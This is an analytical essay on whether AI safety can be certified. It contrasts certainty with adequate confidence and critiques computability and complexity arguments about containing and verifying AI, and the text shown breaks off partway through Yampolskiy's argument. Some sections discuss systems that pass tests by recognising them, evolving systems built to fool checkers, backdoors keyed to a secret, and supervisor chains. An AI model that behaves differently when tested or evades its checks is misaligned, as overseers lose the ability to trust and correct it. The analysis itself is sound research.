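# Certainty and adequate confidence: which impossibility arguments about AI safety hold

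## Proof, guarantee and justified confidence: the two claims defined

Impossibility arguments about AI safety are arguments that nobody can show a highly capable AI system to be safe, however careful its developers are. They draw on the theory of computation, the engineering of reliable software and the philosophy of evidence. Most concern superhuman AI, meaning a system more capable than its human assessors in the respects that matter for judging its safety. People often state the conclusion in a sentence like "we can never know that it is safe", which they use to make two different claims.

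The *certainty thesis* is the claim that no obtainable evidence or procedure can establish with certainty that a given AI system is safe. Nobody can prove or guarantee the safety of bridges, reactors or aircraft either, but people still approve and use them.

The *confidence thesis* is the claim that no obtainable evidence can justify the required confidence that a superhuman AI system's risk is below the required limit. It is much stronger than the other claim because, if it is true, assessors cannot reach even the limited, stated confidence about such a system that they rely on to approve bridges and reactors.

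The confidence thesis is a reason to withhold approval, whereas the certainty thesis alone implies only that AI resembles the rest of technology. It is easy to argue for the certainty thesis, which is the weaker claim, and then draw a conclusion that only the confidence thesis supports, so the terms in both need precise definitions.

### Risk, safety and assurance

Part of the difficulty is the meaning of "safe". The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), two of the main bodies that write technical standards, define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who draft standards. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A tolerable risk is one that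 people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The guide's first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which means the same, since ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

The guide acknowledges that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and calls this a misunderstanding. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because readers are likely to take "safety" as an assurance that no risk remains.

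Under the engineering definition, then, a safe system can still do harm. Calling a system safe means claiming that its risk is at or below some limit. Once we specify the harm (such as a collapse, or an accident that kills a thousand people), its severity is fixed, so the risk is just the probability or rate of that harm. The *risk limit* is the highest probability or rate that a decision-maker will accept. Choosing that limit for AI is hard, but the claim that an AI system is safe has the same form as the claim that a helmet is safe.

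ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary standard that the same two bodies publish with the engineers' association IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A regulator therefore needs evidence to have assurance; feeling sure is not enough, and certainty is not required. The standard's definition of a claim also allows for doubt. A claim limits both the values that a property may take and the uncertainty about whether the property stays within those values, for a stated period and under stated conditions.

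American nuclear law rests on a similar idea. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations defines quality assurance as all the planned, systematic work needed to provide "adequate confidence" that a part of the plant will work properly in operation. The definition gives no number for "adequate" and doesn't mention proof. Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules published in March 2026, requires licence holders to run a quality programme in accordance with the same appendix (*Quality assurance*, 2026).

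Developers usually present assurance to a decision-maker in the form of a *safety case*. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it, in essence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It has four parts:

- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means for this system;
- arguments that the system meets them;
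- evidence for the arguments, such as test results;
- a scope, outside which the case no longer holds.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the objective at less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. They also want the developer to explain how confident it is in each step. The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reader otherwise.

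ISO/IEC/IEEE define an assurance case, the general form of a safety case, as a convincing and *sound* argument, and a sound argument has only true premises. If this definition is taken literally, nobody can ever be certain of having written an assurance case. Confidence, though, measures only how far the evidence entitles an assessor to believe the premises, which is a separate matter from whether they are true.

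### Chance, ignorance and the claim and confidence pair

A fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six, and studying it further does not change that. If the die may be loaded, the chance itself is also uncertain, but rolling or weighing the die can reduce that uncertainty. Engineers use the term *epistemic* for uncertainty that comes from what the assessor does not know, as opposed to chance in the system itself. Software involves both. A program may respond to each input in a fixed way, but the inputs it receives depend on chance, and the assessor may not know how many of them would make it fail.

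A bound on risk and the probability that the bound holds need separate numbers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call the two a "(claim, confidence) pair". In "95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 uses", one in 10,000 is the bound on the chance of failure, and 95% is how strongly the evidence supports that bound. In their view, nobody ever knows such a claim with certainty, because doubts remain about the assumptions in the reasoning and the validity of the evidence.

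The two numbers are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day. Past forecasts of sun have failed one time in twenty, so it is fair to be 95% confident in the prediction. That figure describes the forecasting and the grounds for it. The prediction could also contain its own probability, as safety claims often do.

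The stronger the claim, the less confidence a developer can have in it. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer who claims that a system poses no cyber risk at all can probably justify only rather low confidence in that claim. The developer may be entitled to more confidence in a claim that the probability of damage above a certain sum is at most some percentage.

### The two theses stated exactly

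Let $E$ stand for a body of evidence that assessors could obtain: test results, inspections, mathematical proofs, operating records, or all of these together. Let $P(\cdot \mid E)$ be the degree of belief that this evidence justifies. Let $r$ be the risk limit and $c$ the required confidence. Then:

**Certainty thesis.** For every obtainable $E$, $P(\text{safe} \mid E) < 1$.

**Confidence thesis.** For every obtainable $E$, $P(\text{risk} \le r \mid E) < c$.

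The certainty thesis is nearly free. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, has a simple form in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid E)}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{safe})}{P(E \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is not. An assessor who starts with any doubt reaches certainty only if that ratio is infinite, which requires evidence that no unsafe system could have produced. A passed test doesn't meet this requirement, because an unsafe system could also pass.

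Formal proof gets closer to certainty, but a proof derives its conclusion from premises, so the conclusion is certain only if the premises are. In engineering, those premises include the assumption that the mathematical model matches the machine. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" software properties turn out to be false. A guarantee, meaning a promise that failure cannot happen, requires both a valid proof and true premises.

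Adequate confidence requires only a finite likelihood ratio, whereas certainty requires an infinite one. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 19 brings an assessor to 95% confidence and a ratio of 999 to 99.9%, though evidence that strong may be hard to get. An argument that evidence for safety can never have an infinite likelihood ratio therefore supports only the certainty thesis. To support the confidence thesis, an argument has to show that the likelihood ratio has an upper limit below what $r$ and $c$ require.

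The confidence thesis entails the certainty thesis. If the confidence thesis is true, $P(\text{risk} \le r \mid E)$ is below one for every obtainable $E$, because $c$ cannot exceed one. If "safe" means that the risk is within the limit, this is the certainty thesis. If "safe" means that there is no risk at all, its probability is no higher, because that condition is harder to meet than staying under $r$. If "safe" means that no harm will happen, certainty is still out of reach, because the assessor gives some probability to a risk above $r$ and therefore some probability to harm.

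The certainty thesis, however, does not entail the confidence thesis. Suppose the best obtainable evidence justifies 99.9% confidence that the risk is within the limit, and the decision-maker requires 99%. Certainty is unobtainable, but the evidence meets the requirement, so the certainty thesis is true and the confidence thesis is false.

The confidence thesis has no truth value until someone specifies $r$ and $c$, so the claim "We cannot be confident that it is safe" is incomplete without them. If $r$ is one, any probability of harm is acceptable and the thesis is false of every system. If $c$ is one, the thesis becomes the certainty thesis. Between those extremes, the answer can depend on the values chosen even when the evidence is the same. For example, an assessor might be entitled to 99% confidence that a system's yearly risk is under one in a thousand, 90% confidence that it is under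 one in 10,000, and 50% confidence that it is under one in a million. If the requirement is 95% confidence, this evidence is sufficient for a limit of one in a thousand but not for the other two.

### In principle, with known methods, before deployment

The word "obtainable" also needs care, because people who defend the confidence thesis quantify over different bodies of evidence.

The *in-principle* version covers all the evidence anyone could ever gather, by any method. The *known-methods* version covers only what present techniques can yield. The *pre-deployment* version covers what assessors can collect before the system goes into use, whether by present methods or better ones. The in-principle version entails the other two, since evidence that nobody can ever obtain cannot be obtained today or before release. Neither of the other two entails the other.

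These three kinds of impossibility also call for different responses. Research can overturn a known-methods impossibility. Careful, staged release can get around a pre-deployment impossibility if people can survive the early failures. Neither helps against an in-principle impossibility, so the remaining options are to leave the system unbuilt or accept a less strict $r$ or $c$.

Much specialist writing is of the known-methods kind. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that developers did not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. They called for research into new techniques, which suggests they did not think the problem insoluble. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can reach the very high confidence that the most serious harms would require.

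Later authors have cited a 1993 article by Littlewood and Strigini for a stronger claim than it made. The article considered requirements that some aircraft equipment fail less than once in a billion hours, and concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating such extreme dependability in systems that rely on complex software. This conclusion concerned the methods known at the time, and mainly evidence gathered before a system goes into operation. Later authors, many of them sympathetic, cited it as setting a fixed limit on the dependability that can be validated, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per use. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini denied having said this. The limits depend on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it, and what they know about systems of its type. Because all of these change over time, Littlewood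 and Strigini thought it would be "absurd" to claim the same limits for every system. They still believed that the limits were real and that some systems had requirements beyond them.

### Lack of confidence in safety is not confidence in disaster

The confidence thesis puts $P(\text{risk} \le r \mid E)$ below $c$. When $c$ is high, this probability can be below $c$ and still be high, so the thesis does not imply that the system will probably do harm.

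Take a limit of one in ten million per year and a required confidence of 95%. Suppose that the best obtainable evidence justifies 90% confidence that the risk is within the limit, and that in the remaining 10% of cases the risk is one in 100,000. The evidence falls short, and if nothing better is obtainable the confidence thesis is true of this system. Yet the overall probability of harm in a year is only about one in a million:

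$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

If catastrophe were instead nearly certain within the remaining 10%, its overall probability would be about one in ten, which would be dreadful. The confidence thesis alone does not distinguish between these cases, so anyone who wants to conclude that disaster is likely needs a separate argument about how bad the possibilities that haven't been ruled out are and how much weight they deserve.

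A safety case starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues otherwise. This can mislead, because the presumption is a rule about who has to make the argument. A regulator who rejects a weak safety case has judged the argument inadequate, and may have no view on whether the system is dangerous. The rejection can still be right if the stakes are high enough.

### A bridge

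European engineers design bridges and buildings to the Eurocodes, a shared set of structural standards. The Eurocodes express the required reliability as an index, $\beta$. Let $R$ be the load that a structural member can bear and $L$ the load that it has to bear. Both vary, so the margin $R - L$ varies too, and the member fails if the margin drops to zero. The index is the average margin divided by its standard deviation:

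$$\beta = \frac{\mu_{R-L}}{\sigma_{R-L}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula for the failure probability is exact when the margin is normally distributed. In *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee for the basic volume, gives $\beta = 3.8$ as the central reference value for a design lifetime of 50 years. National authorities set the actual target. An index of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 14,000 over the 50 years. For a major bridge the target may be 4.3, or about one in 120,000.

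In everyday work, the designer skips these calculations, multiplies permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, and checks that the structure still holds. On average, a design that follows these rules should meet the target.

So the bridge has a stated bound but no proof. The bound is also less reliable than its decimal places suggest. Formichi notes that the Eurocode makes no allowance for gross human errors, and its first-generation text describes the failure probabilities as notional values that need not match actual failure rates.

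Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the index for 810 typical design cases with wind, snow and imposed loads. Countries may adopt any of three load formulas, and the weighted average was somewhat below 3.8 under all of them, ranging from 3.48 to 3.74. Under the formula with the best average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. These values correspond to failure probabilities from roughly one in 120 to one in 300,000, for designs that all comply with the rules. The absolute values depend on the modelling assumptions, and Köhler and colleagues advise interpreting them with caution. They add that in about 20 years of use, nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result of these formulas.

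Much of the confidence comes from that record. When a recalculation pointed to a load factor for snow of 2.35 instead of 1.5, the background report that Formichi quotes urged caution about the change, partly because the track record showed no urgent need for it. Nobody has assigned a $c$ to the bridge's $r$. Confidence in the target comes from the calculation and from the many structures still standing, and the first system of a new type cannot have that second kind of evidence.

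### A reactor

Analysts usually express the risk of a whole nuclear plant as a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation that damage the reactor's core. That frequency depends partly on the protection system, which has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. The requirement for that system is a single probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and Strigini give it as $10^{-7}$ for Sizewell B, a British reactor, and as $10^{-9}$ for the UK EPR, a later design that was still a proposal when they wrote.

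Suppose a protection system faces one demand a year for 60 years and just meets the $10^{-7}$ requirement. The chance that it fails at least once is about six in a million. As with the bridge, the stated bound is above zero, and there is no proof that the system stays within it.

The number is a requirement, however, and whether anyone can justify confidence that a given system meets it is a separate question. Littlewood and Strigini were doubtful. They observed that the target had become a hundred times stricter in 20 years, without matching progress in validating systems against such targets. They saw a few honest options. People could deploy such a system and admit that their confidence in it was limited, or decline to deploy it. They could also set a less stringent requirement, at least for the system's early life, and openly treat that choice as a political decision about acceptable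 risk.

This complicates the comparison on which the confidence thesis rests. A stated target of $10^{-9}$ is not evidence of justified confidence in $10^{-9}$, and for a pair that demanding, at least the pre-deployment version of the thesis may well be true of an ordinary reactor's software. Anyone who claims that AI cannot reach the standard of bridges and reactors should therefore use the confidence that assessors of those systems actually have as the standard. That confidence is lower than the stated targets suggest and, for bridges at least, depends considerably on experience.

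## Computability arguments that no procedure can guarantee safety

The most rigorous impossibility arguments about AI safety come from the theory of computation. They start from undisputed theorems that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s and Henry Rice in 1953. It remains an open question how much these theorems imply for an assessor who is judging one particular system and needs a stated level of confidence in it, not a guarantee.

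### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts from one to ten stops, whereas one that searches for a number larger than itself never does. With longer programs, it can be very hard to tell. The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines, in finite time, whether the program stops on that input.

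Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose there were such a procedure, $D$. A programmer could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of a program and uses $D$ to predict whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. $G$ then runs forever if $D$ predicts that the program stops, and stops if $D$ predicts that it runs forever. When $G$ receives its own code, it does the opposite of what $D$ predicts, so $D$ is not always right.

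Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no amount of watching can confirm that it runs forever, because a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one. Computer scientists call a question *undecidable* if no procedure answers every instance of it correctly in finite time.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this result to AI. It considers a procedure that would determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. The proof that no such procedure can exist has five steps.

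1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. The puzzle is whether $T$ stops on $I$.
2. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then does something harmful.
3. If $T$ stops, the new program reaches the harmful step. If $T$ runs forever, it never gets there. The new program is therefore safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.
4. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would reveal whether $T$ stops.
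5. Since $T$ and $I$ could be anything, the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program based on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and "opens the safe", his stand-in for any forbidden act, if it finds a counterexample. It is a few lines long and easy to read, and it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, but the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote. He tested the program for up to a million steps, and it never opened the safe. The same test caught a control program, built on the false claim that every square is below a million, at step 1,001.

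Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would have at least one harmful action available. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. This step is weaker than the proof before it. A machine's ability to run every program doesn't make its harmful action depend on what those programs do. The machine might run each program it receives and never take the harmful action, and a short proof might establish that. The five steps rule out only a procedure that classifies all programs and inputs correctly.

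Rice's theorem extends the result from harm to almost any other behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof is nearly the same. It uses a program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then behaves like a program that has the property, or like one that lacks it if doing nothing already counts as having it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. For example, a procedure can easily check that a program contains no instruction to open the safe, and a program without that instruction never opens it.

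### Which rules finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle goes beyond an impossibility result. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each program may run. The gatekeeper accepts only certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

For the rule "never open the safe", every violation has a certificate, the number of steps after which the safe opens, but compliance does not always have one. For two other rules, certificates can cover neither all the violations nor all the compliant programs. The first requires that the program's published output not depend on a secret. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output that has ended looks the same as one that is slow. The second requires that every request eventually get an answer, which no finite record can establish for infinitely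 many possible requests.

In general, certificates can confirm every program in a category only if, for each program, some finite record of its visible behaviour proves that it belongs, whatever it does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never does harm" does not. He therefore advises people who write rules to require visible acts where they can.

He also shows that any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program must miss some safe ones. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would open the safe, so they would have certified an unsafe program. Reliable rules therefore never certify it, which means that it never opens the safe and is a safe program that the rules miss. A person who knows that the rules are reliable can still be sure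 the program is safe by following this reasoning.

A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the full $T$ steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so the verdict is wrong whenever it leaves the program enough time to act within the $T$ steps. Real computers are finite, which makes every question about them decidable in principle, but a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ states, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 bits.

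Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But when he wrote programs specifically to defeat a checker, every checker that used less than the full time limit failed on the program written to defeat it, at every limit he tried. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". Random programs are a poor model of AI systems, and he does not offer these rates as estimates for deployed agents. They do show that a short test can correctly classify nearly every program in a particular population even when the property is undecidable over all programs.

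### Systems that rewrite or supervise one another

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that change themselves. Gumbau Mezquita calls a system general if it can compute whatever any computer can and can modify itself without restriction. He accepts that an exhaustive search could determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may be far too long to carry out. His main concern is whether that result still holds after the system next modifies itself.

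He models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. For a broad class of update rules, he proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to that property.

He infers from this that no procedure can determine whether a program *already known to be safe* will still be safe after the update. One of his own examples shows that the inference fails. A program in that example counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes the outputs for all inputs but one. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so the correct prediction for a program known to be safe is always "unsafe" and requires no computation. The undecidable question was whether the program was safe before the update. His conclusion holds for some update rules,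 such as one that reads a puzzle from the program's output and makes the program fail if the puzzle has a solution. Developers would have to find out whether it holds for their own update rule.

A natural response is to have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general system must be general too, so his theorem also applies to it, and the top supervisor in any finite chain lacks a certificate. This rules out an unconditional guarantee from the chain, but the argument assumes that the supervisors rewrite themselves, which a designer could forbid. It also assumes that a checker must be as powerful as what it checks, which interactive proofs give some reason to doubt.

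His last theorem concerns practical checkers, which examine a finite set of inputs at each stage and approve any system that behaves well on all of them. For every such checker, he constructs an evolving system that behaves well on the inputs examined and badly on all others, so the checker wrongly approves it at each stage. The construction depends on knowing in advance which inputs the checker will examine. If assessors draw their test inputs at random after the system is fixed, they will almost certainly expose such a system, unless it can recognise a test. A system that fails on only one input could easily pass, but it would also seldom fail in use if the inputs there resemble those in the tests.

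Gumbau Mezquita applies the point to a developer who certifies a system at 99.9% confidence, allows one modification, and then certifies it again. He calls this a "silent reliability risk", because a system can pass every test and still fail outside the tests. This means only that the likelihood ratio is finite, and an assessor who reports 99.9% rather than 100% has already allowed for that. However, the risk of a wrong certificate does accumulate with repetition. If the doubts at each stage were independent, the chance that every certificate was correct would fall to about 50% after 700 rounds.

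### A system that never makes a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a conclusion that sounds much closer to the confidence thesis. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at the same time. Everything depends on their definitions, which they describe as strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
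- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system $A$ judges whether programs always finish. The proof uses a program that runs $A$ on the program's own code. If $A$ answers that the program finishes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it finishes at once. A safe $A$ cannot give that answer, because giving it would make it false, so the program finishes. People who assume that $A$ is safe can work this out, but $A$ has to abstain. Humans can therefore provably solve a problem that $A$ cannot, so $A$ is not an AGI.

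These definitions do not involve harm. The result is that a system that never errs must leave some questions about itself unanswered. This limits what the system can do, but it is not evidence of danger. The result also does not limit how confident anyone can be in $A$. By the same reasoning, an assessor who is 99% confident that $A$ never errs can be at least 99% confident that the program finishes.

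Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a looser standard, in which the probability that $A$ answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. Even under this standard, $A$ always abstains on at least one program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, so the result again limits what $A$ can answer. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that real deployments could rely on more practical definitions of safety and trust.

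### The order of the quantifiers

Let $V$ stand for a checking procedure and $p$ for a program. The halting and Rice results have this form:

$$\text{for every } V \text{ there is a } p \text{ on which } V \text{ gives no correct verdict.}$$

It is easy to mistake this for a different claim:

$$\text{there is a } p \text{ on which every } V \text{ gives no correct verdict.}$$

Undecidability applies to large classes of programs, never to a single program. For any one program, either the procedure that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. This doesn't help an assessor, who needs grounds for choosing between them, but such grounds may well exist. For example, suppose a program behaves unsafely only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe, even though the halting problem would remain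 undecidable.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies more directly to individual programs. Any consistent proof system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Gumbau Mezquita points out that some safe AI systems therefore cannot be proved safe within it. However, the unprovable cases depend on the proof system, and a stronger one can settle some of them. The theorem gives no reason to think that a particular AI is one of the unprovable cases.

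These theorems therefore do not establish even the certainty thesis for a given system. That thesis rests on doubts about the premises of any proof. The theorems support the claim that no general method will certify every safe system and no unsafe ones.

These arguments are even further from the confidence thesis, because they contain no probabilities. Pérez-Acle states explicitly that his theorems do not give a probability of harm. The nearest he comes is a result about checkers that make random choices. If such a checker gave the correct verdict with probability at least two thirds on every program, someone could convert it into a checker that is always right, which is impossible. This does not cap anyone's confidence at 67%, because the two thirds has to hold for *every* program, including those written to defeat the checker. An assessor's confidence concerns one program, and depends on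 how likely that program is to be one the checker fails on.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can determine, for every system in a sufficiently broad class, whether it will keep its goal forever. The paper also calculates, without using this undecidability result, how often people should check an agent's work. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least 95%, given that the earlier units were, a run of 13 units is entirely correct with probability of at least about 51%. If each check also repairs an incorrect result with probability at least 99%, the chance that any of the eight checkpoints in a 100-unit task remains wrong is at most 3.83%. These figures are illustrative and are only as reliable as the evidence for the 95% and the 99%.

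The proofs also apply to spreadsheets, web browsers and banking software written in ordinary programming languages, because they don't depend on a program being intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. If undecidability ruled out adequate confidence in an AI system, it would rule it out for all of these programs too.

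Some people who argue for impossibility accept that their arguments rule out only a guarantee of safety. *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, by Haider, defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this is unattainable, but adds that verification can still be probabilistic and recommends managing risk with a small, non-zero error rate. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes instead that anything less than 100% safety is not enough. That conclusion needs its own defence because it is a view about how much confidence to demand.

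### Checkers that reject too much and machines that always stop

Engineers already work around undecidability by settling for less than the general decision procedure that the theorems rule out. The Linux operating system runs small extension programs in its core only if a verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless programs. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the recipient can check. The Ethereum network limits the computation that any transaction may use.

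Pérez-Acle works out when this kind of gatekeeping can succeed. Let $P$ be all the permitted programs and $O$ those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set $A$ such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

and a procedure that always determines whether a program is in $A$. If the obligations are modest, such a set can exist even though nobody can recognise all of $P$. The cost is the safe programs left outside $A$. In an exhaustive study of very small machines, he used the simplest rule, which admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

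Alfonseca and colleagues do not think restrictions of this kind can help with superintelligence. They expect such a machine to use a full programming language and take the state of the world as its input, because it could not otherwise help with problems like epidemics and climate change. This is a prediction about which designs will be useful and does not follow from the theorem.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that developers could build models only from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, which yields infinitely many provably aligned models. They also propose designing the model so that it always stops after finitely many steps. Alignment would then be built into the architecture,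 and developers would not have to test for it afterwards.

Gumbau Mezquita has two replies. The first is that, by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite machines, even though each can be checked on its own. A system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. The second is that checking even one finite machine can take far too long. Chess has about $10^{44}$ positions, and a correct evaluation exists for each, but no computer could work through them all.

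Neither reply shows that the proposal is impossible. Melo and colleagues need to certify only the machines that developers build from proven parts, not every finite machine, and a proof that accompanies the construction can replace an exhaustive search. The worry about self-modification is fair if the system can rewrite itself into something outside the proven set. Its designers would have to prevent that, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed list of permitted modifications can exempt a system from his theorem, while somewhat limiting its capacity for self-improvement.

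The main difficulty with the proposal is practical. Making a machine stop is easy, and a language model with a limit on answer length already stops. Proving that a machine's operations are aligned is much harder, because someone must first define alignment precisely. Large language models also get their behaviour from training, not from an assembly of proven parts, so developers would have to build AI differently.

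### Hardness with a non-zero error tolerance

Time limits and restricted designs remove undecidability, but verification can still require too much computation. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying an AI system is intractable "even for non-zero error tolerances". This would be a more serious challenge than undecidability, because a risk limit allows some error.

The proof uses logical formulas with $m$ true-or-false variables. A formula is a tautology if it is true under all $2^m$ settings of those variables. Recognising tautologies is *coNP-complete*, which means that one counterexample refutes a formula quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that none exists. Yao turns a formula into an AI system that takes $m$ bits as input and behaves safely exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is perfectly safe if the formula is a tautology.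 Otherwise, it is unsafe on at least one of the $2^m$ inputs, so its error rate is at least $2^{-m}$. A fast method for telling whether the error rate is within some tolerance $\varepsilon < 2^{-m}$ would therefore also recognise tautologies quickly.

A single input is a $2^{-m}$ share of all possible inputs, so a tolerance below $2^{-m}$ permits no unsafe inputs and is equivalent to zero tolerance. Yao claims that the requirement of $10^{-9}$ used in high-stakes fields "falls squarely within" the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But $10^{-9}$ is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is 29 or less. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try every one. The threshold shrinks as $m$ grows, so more complex systems are further outside the region that the proof covers.

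A different construction would repair part of the claim. It starts with a system that is already unsafe on as many inputs as the tolerance allows, then adds the formula, so that one counterexample pushes the system over the limit. Determining exactly which side of the limit the system is on is then as hard as recognising tautologies, even for larger tolerances. But the hard cases differ by one input in $2^m$, and no assessor needs to detect such a difference. Sampling can bound the error rate without doing so, and the number of tests required depends on the tolerance, not on $m$ or the complexity of the system. For example, about three billion random inputs without a failure would support 95% confidence that the rate is below $10^{-9}$, as long as the inputs in use come from the same distribution.

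A separate theorem by Yao is meant to extend impossibility results from zero tolerance to every positive tolerance. Its proof treats the systems that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. In one of Yao's own simulations, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (about 186) had a hazard probability below 0.01, whereas the theorem implies that the share should be zero.

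Yao also argues that verifying a system with a hidden backdoor that depends on a secret cryptographic key is as hard as breaking the cryptography. But the system in this construction behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so the chance that 20 random tests would all miss the problem is about one in a million. A backdoor that opened on one secret input would be much harder to find. Random tests would correctly show that it seldom opens by accident, but they would not protect against someone who knew the secret.

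Worst-case hardness usually makes it impractical to exhaustively check a large AI system that nobody designed to be checkable, so assessors' confidence has to come from tests, inspection and other evidence short of proof. How much confidence that evidence justifies depends on the evidence and the system. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows across a whole family of systems, and the system being assessed may or may not be a hard case.

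Yao anticipates this objection and replies that we should expect the worst case with advanced AI. A capable system with aims that its developers did not intend would look for situations in which its safeguards fail, and it might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. If so, its failure rate on random inputs is a poor guide to its risk. This is the best argument in the paper, but it depends on a premise about the system's aims and abilities that none of the theorems proves. An assessor can look for evidence of such aims in a given system and should adjust their confidence in it accordingly, although the computational complexity of verification is the same whether or not the system has them.

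## How much confidence is adequate when the harm could be extinction

Theorems about computation do not establish the confidence thesis, but someone could still reach it by arguing that nothing short of certainty is adequate when the harm could be human extinction. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues this about a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, which he treats as the worst case. His argument has three steps:

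1. No such system can be 100% safe. The best that people can hope for is "safer AI".
2. Extinction allows no second chance. People may get several attempts at easier control problems, but only one at the hardest.
3. Therefore, less than 100% is "not a sufficient level of safety" where extinction is possible.

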